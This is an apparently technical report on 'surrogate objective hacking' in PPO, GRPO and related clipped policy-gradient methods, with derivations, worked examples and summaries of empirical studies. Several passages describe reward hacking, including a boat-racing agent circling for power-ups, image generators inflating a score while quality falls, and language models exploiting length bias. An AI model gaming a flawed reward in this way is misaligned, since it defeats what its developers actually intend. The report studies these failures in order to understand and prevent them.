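# Surrogate objective hacking in PPO and other clipped policy-gradient methods

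## What PPO maximises, and what it means to hack it

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers now also use PPO and its descendants to train large language models, for instance to solve mathematics problems.

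PPO maximises a surrogate objective rather than reward itself. It computes the surrogate from samples produced by a slightly older version of the policy. When the surrogate rises, the reward the policy earns usually rises too. Surrogate objective hacking occurs when training raises the surrogate in a way that leaves that reward unchanged or lowers it.

### Policy, return and advantage

The policy is the model being trained. In each situation, or state s, it assigns a probability π_θ(a|s) to every available action a, where θ stands for the model's parameters. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

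The return is the sum of the rewards a policy collects in one complete run. *Part 1* of OpenAI's Spinning Up course describes the goal of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over many runs. If a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected return is its success rate.

The advantage measures how much better one action is than the policy's average choice in the same state:

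A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s onward. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over actions drawn from the policy, so true advantages average to zero under that policy. In practice nobody knows Q or V exactly, so PPO trains a second network to predict V and uses it to estimate advantages.

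The policy gradient is the direction in which to change θ so that the expected return rises fastest. For a single decision with reward R(a), the expected return is the sum over actions of π_θ(a)·R(a). Its gradient is the sum of ∇π_θ(a)·R(a), and since ∇π = π·∇log π, that equals the average of ∇log π_θ(a)·R(a) over actions drawn from the policy. An average of that kind is something a trainer can estimate from samples. Subtracting a baseline such as V from R changes nothing on average, because the probabilities always sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. That leaves the estimator PPO starts from:

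g = average of ∇log π_θ(a|s)·A

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, carries the derivation through for runs of many steps.

### The clipped objective

The estimator holds for samples from the current policy. After one step of training the policy has changed and the samples are out of date, yet fresh samples are expensive, and PPO is an attempt to get several steps out of each batch. It does so with the probability ratio:

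r = π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

A ratio of 1.3 means that the new policy is 30% more likely than the old one to take the sampled action. At the start of an update the two policies are identical and every r equals 1. The average of r·A is the simplest surrogate, and at r = 1 its gradient is exactly the policy gradient estimator. Further out there is trouble, because with no limit on r an optimiser can keep multiplying the probability of any action that happened to do well in the batch. Schulman and colleagues therefore clip the ratio to a band around 1 and take the lower of the clipped and unclipped values:

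L(θ) = average of min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

The function clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) returns r inside the band and the nearer edge outside it. With ε = 0.2, the value Schulman and colleagues suggest, a single term comes out like this:

| Ratio r | Term when A = +1 | Term when A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | −1.3 |

Raising the good action's ratio from 1 to 1.3 lifts the term only to 1.2, because the term is flat once the ratio passes 1.2 and the sample then contributes no gradient. For the bad action, the term is flat below a ratio of 0.8, so cutting the ratio to 0.7 gives −0.8 instead of the unclipped −0.7. In the other two off-centre entries, the policy has moved in the wrong direction, making the good action less likely or the bad action more likely. The minimum leaves those entries unclipped, so the gradient still pushes the ratio back.

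Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, proves that the whole expression reduces to min(r·A, A + ε|A|). Each term has a ceiling and no floor. (Liu writes w for the probability ratio. Here w is kept for something else.)

Clipping made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty on large policy changes, the average was −0.39, though it was negative only because of a very bad score on one task. The clip removes the gain from moving the policy further but doesn't prevent the move, and OpenAI's course page on the algorithm, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. The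 course's code allows up to 80 gradient steps per batch by default and stops early if the two policies become too different.

### GRPO, and a general form with weights

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipped term and changes where the advantage comes from. PPO's value network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and language models usually receive a reward only at the last token, which makes it hard to predict value accurately at every token before it. GRPO drops the network. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses, scores them, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

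A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the basic version every token of response i receives the same advantage A_i. The objective then averages twice, first over the tokens t of a response, whose length is |o_i|, and then over the group:

J_GRPO(θ) = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min( r_{i,t}·A_i, clip(r_{i,t}, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i ) − β·KL

The last term penalises drift from a fixed reference model. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different two probability distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Some later recipes leave this term out.

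Because of the inner average, a response of 50 tokens counts as much as one of 5,000. A variant called DAPO, as described in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), instead divides the sum over all tokens once, by the total number of tokens in the group, so longer responses count more.

That difference amounts to a choice of weights, and it helps to have a formula with room for any such choice:

J(θ, w) = (1/N) Σ_i w_i · min( r_i·A_i, clip(r_i, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i )

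N is the number of samples, and w_i is an auxiliary weight that multiplies sample i's term but plays no part in how the policy runs. A sample may be one action, one token, or a whole response whose token terms have already been averaged. Plain PPO sets every w_i to 1. With whole responses as samples, GRPO does the same (ignoring its KL penalty), while DAPO's averaging corresponds to setting w_i to the response's length divided by the group's mean length. The formula is a common notation for several methods and need not be run as an algorithm itself. Auxiliary weights can be trained along with the policy, computed from the policy's output, or set by a rule that stays fixed during training.

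### Why the surrogate's value is not a score

At the start of an update, every ratio is 1, so every clipped term equals A_i and the weighted form reduces to the average of w_i·A_i. If the weights are equal and the advantages are centred, meaning that they sum to zero over the batch, this average is zero no matter how good or bad the policy is.

Suppose a weak model answers one question in four correctly, and GRPO draws four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are about +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. A stronger model gets three out of four right, so its advantages are about +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for the wrong one. The advantages sum to zero for both models, so the surrogate starts at zero in both cases, even though the return has tripled from 0.25 to 0.75.

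The amount by which the surrogate can then rise is no better a measure of policy quality. In Liu's form, each term can rise from A to at most A + ε|A|, so a centred, equally weighted batch can gain at most ε times the average size of its advantages. For right-or-wrong rewards with a share p of correct answers, this limit is 2ε√(p(1−p)). With ε = 0.2, it is 0.2 when half the answers are correct, about 0.17 at both one quarter and three quarters, and about 0.10 at fifteen sixteenths. Once more than half the answers are correct, the limit therefore falls as the policy improves. When every answer is correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is zero and the group carries no information, which is why DAPO discards such groups, along with those in which every answer is wrong.

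The policy can still learn when the surrogate is zero. The advantages cancel in the surrogate's value, but the gradient multiplies each one by ∇log π, which differs between responses, so its terms generally don't cancel. *DeepSeekMath* made only one policy update after each round of sampling, so the optimiser always worked at r = 1 and, by the formula, the reward part of the objective was zero at every update. Over that run, the model's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

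Users of GRPO software see the same zero and mistake it for a bug. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a reply explains that with one update per batch the normalised advantages sum to zero, leaving only the KL penalty in the loss. The user's gradient norms were roughly 0.06 to 0.12, so the model was still changing. A forum reply is a weak source, but its algebra is easy to check.

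The zero is exact only under the two conditions named. With PPO's learned value network, the estimated advantages need not sum to zero in a batch, and the main text of Schulman and colleagues' paper does not mention centring them, though an implementation can add that step. Any remaining offset comes from errors in the value network and chance in the sample, and it doesn't measure how good the policy is either. Unequal weights also move the starting point. Suppose a group holds two responses, a correct one of 100 tokens with A = +1 and a wrong one of 300 tokens with A = −1. GRPO's averaging gives zero, while DAPO's gives (100 − 300)/400 = −0.5 for the same policy and responses.

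OpenAI gives a related warning about the older, unclipped policy-gradient loss. Lowering this loss with further steps on the same batch doesn't guarantee a higher return, although people who come from other kinds of machine learning expect a falling loss to mean progress. OpenAI's advice is that "you should only care about average return". PPO's surrogate is somewhat more reliable than that loss, because a mathematical bound relates surrogates of its kind to the return as long as the policy stays close to the old one. But the bound concerns changes from one policy to the next, so the surrogate's value still doesn't measure how well a policy performs.

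### Hacking the surrogate and hacking the reward

The surrogate can rise for reasons unrelated to the return. For example, if four responses have advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1 and equal weights, the surrogate starts at zero, and the policy can raise it to at most 0.2 by changing its behaviour. If the weights change to 2, 2, 0 and 0 while the policy stays fixed, the average weight and every ratio are still 1, but the surrogate jumps to (2 + 2)/4 = 1, five times that maximum. The return is unchanged because the model still gives the same answers with the same probabilities. An optimiser with access to w can raise the surrogate this way without intent or understanding, simply by following the gradient with respect to the weights.

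Reward hacking is a different and much better-known failure. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, describes it as training on a flawed proxy reward until the proxy stops tracking the true objective and the policy does badly on that objective. The usual example, which Clark and Amodei described in 2016, is a boat-racing game in which the trained boat went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The optimisation worked, since the boat did earn the game's reward. The fault was in the reward itself, and a better surrogate would, if anything, have produced the circling sooner.

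The two problems therefore need different fixes. A designer who finds the boat going in circles has to change the reward, but in the example with the weights the reward may be perfect, so changing it would not help. Measuring the return on fresh runs will usually distinguish the two problems. Under surrogate objective hacking, the surrogate rises but the return does not, while under reward hacking the measured return rises too, and only someone who looks at the behaviour will notice the problem. A single training run can suffer from both.

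"Surrogate objective hacking" is not an established term. One search of the preprint literature and one of the open web found no paper that uses the phrase, but neither search tool matches exact phrases reliably, so somebody may well have used it. The nearest published term is "objective-level hacking", from *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026). That paper also distinguishes its phenomenon from reward hacking, because reward hacking exploits a faulty checker of answers, while objective-level hacking arises in the objective itself when something distorts the weights on individual tokens. The term is narrower, because the paper coins it to explain one kind of instability in training large language models and does not consider weights that an optimiser trains directly.

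## When the plain clipped objective and the return part ways

With every auxiliary weight fixed at 1, an optimiser can raise the surrogate only by changing the policy, which rules out the trick from the four-response example, where the weights changed but the model stayed the same. But the surrogate only approximates the change in return, and an optimiser can raise it by exploiting errors in the approximation as easily as by improving the return.

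### From an exact identity to an approximation

The surrogate comes from an exact formula, the performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. For an old policy π_old and any new policy π,

J(π) − J(π_old) = average over runs of π of Σ_t A_old(s_t, a_t)

where J is the expected return and A_old is the advantage under the old policy. In words: run the new policy, score each of its actions by the old policy's advantages, and add up the scores. The average total is exactly the improvement in return. To see why, note that A_old(s_t, a_t) is, on average, the reward at step t plus V_old of the next state minus V_old of the current one. Along a run the V terms cancel in pairs. What remains is the run's total reward minus V_old of the first state, and those two average to J(π) and J(π_old).

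A trainer can't use the identity directly, because it requires runs of a policy that doesn't exist yet. Multiplying by the ratio r turns an average over the old policy's actions in a state into an average over the new policy's actions. But the surrogate still averages over the states the old policy visited, while the average in the identity is over the states the new policy will visit.

An invented game shows how much this can matter. A player who stays outside a room gets 0. A player who enters must pull one of two levers, worth +1 and −1. The old policy enters 10% of the time and then picks the good lever 75% of the time, so its return is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A new policy enters 90% of the time but picks the good lever only 45% of the time, so its return is 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09. The return falls by 0.14, but the unclipped surrogate, computed with exact advantages, rises by 0.34. Entering more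 often adds 0.40, calculated with the old policy's lever choices, and the worse lever choices subtract only 0.06 because the old policy rarely entered.

The error of −0.48 is twice the product of the two changes in probability, +0.8 and −0.3. If both changes are a tenth as large, the surrogate rises by 0.034 and the error shrinks a hundredfold, to about −0.005. This is why PPO and related methods are designed to keep each new policy close to the old one.

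For language models, this error depends on what counts as an action. If a whole response is one action, the only state is the prompt, which the policy doesn't influence, so the error disappears. But PPO and GRPO normally compute a ratio for every token, so the state also includes the text so far, which the new policy might have written differently.

Small steps do not correct the error from replacing the true advantages with estimates on a finite batch. Even a constant error in every advantage can matter here, although it cancels out of the plain policy gradient like any other baseline. Liu shows that such a shift generally changes which policy is optimal under the clipped objective with a KL penalty.

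### What the trust-region bound guarantees

Schulman, Levine and colleagues turned "close to the old policy" into a theorem in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the paper that introduced PPO's predecessor, TRPO. The theorem uses a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which shrinks a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Write L(π) for the unclipped surrogate, summed over steps with the same discount. Then

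J(π) ≥ J(π_old) + L(π) − C · (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4γ·max|A| / (1−γ)²

The two sides are equal at π = π_old, so any policy change that raises the right-hand side above its starting value must also raise the return. The right-hand side is therefore a surrogate that cannot be hacked, as long as the advantages are exact.

This guarantee requires very small steps. With γ = 0.99, C is about 39,600 times the largest advantage, while L can't exceed 100 times the largest advantage. Once the KL divergence in any single state passes roughly 0.0025, the bound no longer guarantees improvement. By comparison, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined TRPO runs with KL limits between 0.04 and 0.13.

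TRPO gets those larger steps by replacing the penalty with a limit δ on the KL divergence. In practice, it limits the average divergence over sampled states rather than the maximum. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later derived bounds on how far the return can fall in one step of this average version. These bounds depend on δ and are weaker than a guarantee that the return will rise.

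Recent work on language models relies on the same theorem and makes the same substitution. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound with the largest divergence over all prompts, then replaces that maximum with a batch average to make the problem tractable. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound using total variation, half the summed absolute difference between two sets of probabilities. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) concludes that raising the surrogate guarantees improvement as long as the deviation stays controlled, but the guarantee also requires the surrogate's gain to exceed the penalty.

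PPO drops both the penalty and the limit on policy change. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values makes its objective a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, but not necessarily on the return. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, and updates can move the policy arbitrarily far beyond the region where the objective has a nonzero gradient. However, the same paper notes that the clipped objective fits mirror learning, a theoretical framework that guarantees the return never falls.

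Both statements can be true because the guarantee assumes an idealised update, with exact advantages and a free choice of probabilities in every state. In each state the clipped objective starts at zero, so maximising it there cannot make it negative. The new policy's average advantage in that state is at least as large as the objective, so it isn't negative either. If this holds in every state, the identity sums averages that are never negative, whichever states the new policy visits.

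A neural network can't adjust its policy in each state independently, since all states share its parameters. In the door game, the new policy's average advantage was +0.4 outside the room and −0.6 inside. Together, the gain outside and the loss inside raise an objective that averages over the old policy's visits.

### What clipping leaves free

Where a clipped term is flat, no gradient pulls the ratio back towards 1. Liu points out that for a fixed positive advantage, every ratio from 1+ε upward gives the same maximum. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, add that clipping doesn't limit the size of a single step. Every update begins at r = 1, where no term is flat, and one large step can carry a ratio well outside the clipping range before clipping has any effect.

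Ratios also leave the range because all samples share the policy's parameters. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) derives a condition under which this happens. When a sample's ratio is already past the edge, its own term contributes nothing to the gradient, but a small enough step will still move the ratio further out if the gradient from the rest of the batch points that way. Across a million samples from benchmark tasks, this condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum add to the effect because they keep applying gradients from before the term's gradient became zero.

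The plain clipped objective and the return can diverge even with two prompts and one parameter. Suppose the prompts are equally likely and each has two possible answers, a and b. The policy gives answer a probability σ(3θ) on prompt 1 and σ(θ) on prompt 2, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training starts at θ = 0, where every answer has probability 0.5. The batch contains answer a once for each prompt, each with an estimated advantage of +1, and the clipping parameter ε is 0.2. On prompt 2 the estimate is right, because a earns +1 and b earns −1. On prompt 1 it may be right, or it may have the wrong sign, in which case a earns −1 and b earns +1.

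| θ | Ratio on prompt 1 | Ratio on prompt 2 | Surrogate | Return if both estimates are right | Return if prompt 1's is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.135 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 1.13 | +0.13 | −0.07 |
| 0.405 | 1.54 | 1.20 | 1.20 | +0.37 | −0.17 |

At θ = 0.135 the first ratio reaches 1.2 and its term becomes constant. The second term is still rising, so θ keeps growing until the second ratio also reaches 1.2. By then the first ratio is 1.54. Plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05 reaches this point in about two dozen steps, well within the number that PPO implementations take on one batch.

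The surrogate climbs to 1.2 whether or not the estimates are right. The overshoot increases the return further when both are right, but when the first is wrong, the last stretch of the climb adds another 0.07 to the surrogate and more than doubles the loss in return. The overshoot therefore isn't harmful in itself, but it removes the limit on how much one bad estimate can reduce the return.

According to Liu, sharing parameters is also one of the factors that can keep ratios moderate, because samples with positive and negative advantages pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Which effect is stronger depends on the batch.

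Even if every sampled ratio stayed within the clipping range, the policy could still leave the trust region, because the ratios measure only the sampled actions. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the new one gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the batch contains only the first action, its ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence from old to new is infinite because the third action's probability has fallen to 0. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen with any three or more actions, and with continuous actions too. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) uses a looser standard, total variation, under which training effectively enforces a trust region if the ratios stay between 0.5 and 2.

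### What happened in simulated robots and games

PPO did not meet even that standard when Wang and colleagues ran it with ε = 0.2 on six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with ten random seeds per task. The largest ratios went above 4 on every task. On Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30% of all ratios were outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 at the end of an update.

The same experiments give good evidence that clipping still matters. When Wang and colleagues widened ε to 0.6 or removed clipping, the ratios grew much larger and training failed on all the tasks. They contrast this with an earlier conclusion by Ilyas's group that PPO's performance comes from implementation tricks rather than clipping. The evidence fits a middle position, in which clipping restrains the ratios imperfectly but PPO still needs it.

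A tighter restraint on the policy improved the return on some tasks but not others. Wang and colleagues' variant, Truly PPO, subtracts a penalty once the policy has moved too far in KL divergence and the sample's term has improved. Its average reward late in training was 4,085 on Walker2d, against 3,276 for ordinary PPO, and 3,264 against 2,849 on Hopper. On Swimmer it was slightly lower, at 94 against 100. TRPO, which stays closest to the theorem, scored 4,254 on Humanoid, where PPO scored 6,621. The return evidently depends on more than how close the new policy stays to the old one.

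None of this shows directly that the surrogate rises while the return falls. To look for this, Ilyas and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO agents on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. At several stages of training, they plotted the surrogate and the true reward around the current policy. One axis of each plot followed the update the algorithm was about to make, and the other followed a random direction. They estimated the true reward at each plotted point from a million state-action pairs, whereas an ordinary update uses about 2,000.

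Early in training, the surrogate and true reward landscapes roughly agreed. Later, a step that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. When the updates were recomputed from several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely, so noise in small batches could explain most of its earlier mismatch. PPO's update still consistently led towards lower reward.

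That last result is the closest thing in this literature to surrogate objective hacking without auxiliary weights, but the evidence is limited to plots at chosen moments, with no count of how many updates lowered the return over a whole run. PPO also ran with normalised and clipped rewards while TRPO did not, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the clipped objective. And the agents kept improving over training, which would be impossible if most updates lowered the return by much. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this puzzle but don't resolve it. *Cliff Diving* (2022), a later study of reward surfaces, adds that the plots lacked filter normalisation, a rescaling of the directions in parameter space. This omission matters more for comparing the shapes of different landscapes than for judging whether reward fell along the update itself.

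Their other measurements show how rough the estimated advantages can be. On Walker2d the value network fitted its own training target well but missed the true values by about 50%. On Humanoid they compared gradient estimates from ordinary batches with a reference gradient from ten million state-action pairs. The agreement was poor, worsened during training, and across their experiments was sometimes zero or negative.

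Hsu and colleagues built small test cases in which they could trace why PPO fails. In one, the action is a single number, and the reward peaks near −0.9 and is pure noise outside the range from −1.0 to −0.8. PPO with a Gaussian (bell-curve) policy finds the peak and narrows around it, then drifts off at about the tenth round of training, and the reward drops. The narrowing causes this failure because a thinner bell curve has a log-probability that changes more steeply for actions in its tails, so one stray sample can push the policy out of that range in a single step. Clipping does not pull the policy back, and the next batch contains little but noise. A KL penalty made the failure less severe because it pushes back harder the further the policy has moved.

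Another test by Hsu and colleagues has 100 actions. Half give no reward, one gives an average reward of 1, and the others give about 0.5. Clipped PPO settled on a mediocre action in about half of the runs, and still did so in 15% of them after the learning rate was cut a hundredfold. PPO with a KL penalty found the best action in all 20 runs. With 1,000 actions, the KL version succeeded about 30% of the time and the clipped version less than 10%. This is a weakness of clipping, but it differs from surrogate hacking because the return stops rising too early, and the surrogate never increases at the return's expense.

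Repeated passes over the same batch do more serious damage. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) varied the number of passes on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds per setting. Performance collapsed on three of the games and three of the tasks, and it collapsed sooner with more passes. The collapse began in the policy network, where neurons in the last hidden layer became inactive and the layer's rank fell, meaning that its activity varied along fewer independent directions. This decline appeared in five of the six games and seven of the eight MuJoCo set-ups (four tasks, each with two kinds of neuron). Eventually the network gave the same, nearly uniform, action probabilities in every state.

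Moalla and colleagues found that clipping, which is meant to keep each update near the last policy, becomes ineffective at preventing this collapse as the representation decays. The two-prompt example suggests a reason. When a network barely distinguishes one state from another, a gradient from any sample changes the probabilities in all of them, including those whose own terms in the objective have zero gradient. Adding a penalty on changes in the hidden layer's activity reduced the collapse, which is some evidence that the decay is a cause and not just a symptom.

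### Clipping as a brake on reward hacking

In image generators clipping can fail in a lopsided way. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, studied models that turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. Reinforcement learning treats each step as an action, which the model draws from a Gaussian around its own prediction. If an update shifts that prediction by Δμ, and the step's noise has variance σ²dt, then over the old policy's samples

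average of log r = −‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²dt)

The right-hand side is never positive, so a typical ratio drifts below 1. Steps with good outcomes then rarely reach the upper edge at 1+ε, so they keep their full gradient, while steps with bad outcomes cross the lower edge and lose theirs. The average log ratio over samples from the old policy is minus the KL divergence for any two policies, including text models, although the paper presents the drift as peculiar to Gaussian policies. These generators differ in that σ²dt changes from step to step, so a single clipping range is far too loose for the noisy steps and too tight for the less noisy ones.

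In training runs by Wang, Liang and colleagues, the score that the model was optimising kept rising while a separate measure of quality fell, and the pictures lost detail and variety. Since the measured reward rose, this is reward hacking, and the flaw lies in the scoring. The clipped objective did not restrain it. Their remedy, GRPO-Guard, recentres and rescales the log ratio at each step and evens out the gradients between steps. They report that, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, it reached comparable scores on the optimised measure while quality held steady. The rescaled quantity is no longer a ratio of two probabilities, so the derivation from the identity doesn't cover it, and the support for it is empirical.

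*ODIN* (2024) provides direct evidence that clipping limits reward hacking in a language model. It studies the tendency of reward models trained on human preferences to favour long answers. The researchers trained many models under different settings and compared their win scores at a given response length. A win score of 50 means parity with the starting model, and each extra point means that wins outnumber losses by another 1% of the test questions. A smaller ε, which tightens the clipping, raised the best win score attainable at a given length by around 2.5 points. When the researchers also capped the reward, the effect of ε no longer followed a clear pattern.

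This result supports the claim that tighter clipping slows a policy's exploitation of a faulty reward. It is not evidence about whether the surrogate tracks the reward it is built from, which Ilyas and colleagues tested. Clipping can slow reward hacking just by limiting how much the policy changes, even when the surrogate tracks that reward poorly.

*ODIN* also varied how much stale data the training used. With 32 responses per round and training batches of 32, every ratio is 1 and clipping never takes effect. With 256 responses per round, seven-eighths of the training used responses from an outdated policy, so clipping could take effect. Responses grew longer with the older data, and at lengths near the starting model's, win scores were lower than with fresh data. The researchers had expected the older data to reduce hacking.

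## Weights trained on the surrogate itself

Training the weights along with the policy gives an optimiser a way to raise the surrogate that leaves the policy alone. With m_i standing for sample i's clipped term, the weighted objective is

J(θ, w) = (1/N) Σ_i w_i·m_i

Now suppose one optimiser adjusts both θ and w to raise J. The derivation and worked examples below are original to this report, but they use little beyond the formula above.

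### The gradient on a weight

J is linear in each weight, so its derivative is the sample's own clipped term divided by the number of samples:

∂J/∂w_i = m_i / N

At the start of an update, every ratio is 1 and m_i equals A_i. Gradient ascent then raises the weight of each sample with a positive advantage and lowers the weight of each sample with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The policy does not use w when it runs, so the return depends only on θ and its derivative with respect to each weight is zero. Increasing J by changing the weights therefore does not increase the return.

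Training the weights on the surrogate can raise it without changing the model. Suppose two samples have advantages +1 and −1, and their weights are non-negative and sum to 2. When both ratios are 1, the surrogate is J = (w_1 − w_2)/2. Changing the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0) raises J from 0 to 1, but the ratios are still 1 and the model's outputs are unchanged.

Gradient ascent covers this distance fairly quickly. Suppose the weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates two free numbers and rescales the results to a fixed sum. If both numbers start at zero and the step size is 0.1, J reaches 0.9 after about 60 steps.

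For larger batches, it helps to split J into two parts:

J = (mean weight)·(mean of m) + covariance of w and m

With centred advantages and ratios of 1, the mean of m is zero and J equals the covariance. If the weights are non-negative and average 1, J is largest when all the weight is on the sample with the highest advantage, and it then equals that advantage. In a GRPO group with a share p of correct answers, this maximum is √((1−p)/p). With equal weights, the policy can raise J by at most 2ε√(p(1−p)). The maximum gain from the weights is therefore 1/(2εp) times the maximum gain from the policy. With ε = 0.2, this ratio is 5 when half the answers are correct and 40 when one in sixteen is.

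A version of this problem is known from supervised multi-task learning, where one network is trained to minimise a weighted sum of task losses. Since losses are usually positive, the easiest way to reduce the sum is to shrink the weights. *Learning Interpretable Microscopic Features of Tumor by Multi-task Adversarial CNNs* (2020) warns that weights learned directly would quickly converge to zero. *A Generalized Multi-Task Learning Approach to Stereo DSM Filtering in Urban Areas* (2020), a paper on elevation maps, describes trivial solutions in which the weights tend towards minus infinity. The clipped surrogate has terms of both signs, so its weights rise on some samples and fall on others, depending on the sign of the term. This is probably harder to notice, because a network stops learning once all its loss weights reach zero, whereas here training continues and the logged objective looks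 healthy.

### Why clipping does not stop it

Clipping acts on the policy's gradient. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) writes that gradient with an indicator, a factor that is 0 where the clip binds and 1 elsewhere. The gradient on the weight contains no such factor. With ε = 0.2, the four off-centre cases look like this:

| Advantage | Ratio r | Effect on the policy | N × gradient on the weight |
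|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | none | +1.2 |
| −1 | 0.7 | none | −0.8 |
| +1 | 0.7 | pushes r back up | +0.7 |
| −1 | 1.3 | pushes r back down | −1.3 |

In the first row, the sample no longer contributes a gradient to the policy, but its weight still increases at a rate of (1+ε)A. Clipping limits this rate but never reduces it to zero.

The last row is worse. The policy has become more likely to take a bad action, and the unclipped term still pushes it back. But w_i multiplies that corrective gradient, and it falls faster the more likely the bad action has become. An optimiser with access to the weights can improve J by lowering w_i instead of correcting the policy, which weakens the corrective gradient.

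The problem is even worse if weights can be negative. In the two-sample case, weights of 3 and −1 also sum to 2, and J is then 2. A negative weight on a negative advantage gives a positive product, so training now makes the failed answer more likely. Clipping does not prevent this either. It bounds each term from above but not from below, so a term multiplied by −1 has no upper bound, and J can grow without limit as the failed answer becomes more likely.

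### Adding a constant to every advantage

Adding a constant c to every advantage leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, as long as the ratios are 1 and the weights are fixed and independent of the sampled response. This is true for the same reason that subtracting a baseline is safe: ∇log π averages to zero. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) relies on the same identity.

Adding a constant c to every advantage changes the gradient of a trainable weight to (A_i + c)/N. In the two-sample case with c = 2, the advantages become 3 and 1, and without the fixed sum both weights grow forever. With c = −2, the advantages become −1 and −3, and both weights shrink, eventually below zero if nothing prevents it. Such offsets occur in PPO. If a trainer computes advantages as the observed return minus a predicted value, a prediction that is too low by a constant raises every advantage by that constant, which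 would push free weights upward.

Fixing the sum of the weights removes this particular incentive. A constant c added to every advantage then changes J by the same amount, c times the mean weight, however the optimiser distributes the weights, so only differences between advantages matter.

The condition about the sampled response matters in practice because many weights depend on the response's length. If w is a fixed function of the response, the average of w·∇log π is the gradient of the policy's average weight, which is generally not zero. A positive constant then pushes the policy towards responses with larger weights.

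### What the policy learns from the new weights

The spurious gain can do harm because w_i multiplies sample i's gradient in every later policy update, so the weights affect what the policy learns.

On a single prompt with right-or-wrong answers, the effect is milder than one might fear. Let p be the probability of a correct answer. *SoftmaxGRPO* uses two more identities: averaged over the policy's samples, ∇log π counted only on correct answers equals ∇p, and counted only on wrong answers it equals −∇p. Put a weight w₊ on each success, with advantage A₊, and w₋ on each failure, with advantage A₋. The expected gradient at r = 1 is then

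(w₊·A₊ + w₋·|A₋|)·∇p

Any non-negative weights that depend only on success or failure leave the gradient's direction unchanged. In the two-sample case, weights of 1 and 1 give the same gradient as weights of 2 and 0, which is 2∇p per sample.

The noise in the gradient does change. Take a policy with two actions and p = σ(θ) = 0.5. With equal weights, successes and failures each contribute 0.5 to the gradient, so every sample gives the same estimate. With weights of 2 and 0, a success contributes 1 and a failure contributes nothing. The expected gradient is still 0.5, but the estimate now depends on how many successes are sampled. REINFORCE also ignores wrong responses entirely when it runs on 0/1 rewards without a baseline, and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) gives this as the reason for its poor updates.

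When there are many prompts, the weights also determine which ones training focuses on. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng show that, ignoring clipping, reweighting prompts by their success rate ρ amounts to maximising a different reward. Ordinary GRPO, for example, effectively maximises 2·arcsin(√ρ). With a fixed weighting rule, the designer has at least chosen the effective reward, but training the weights on the surrogate shifts that reward during training towards whatever raises J.

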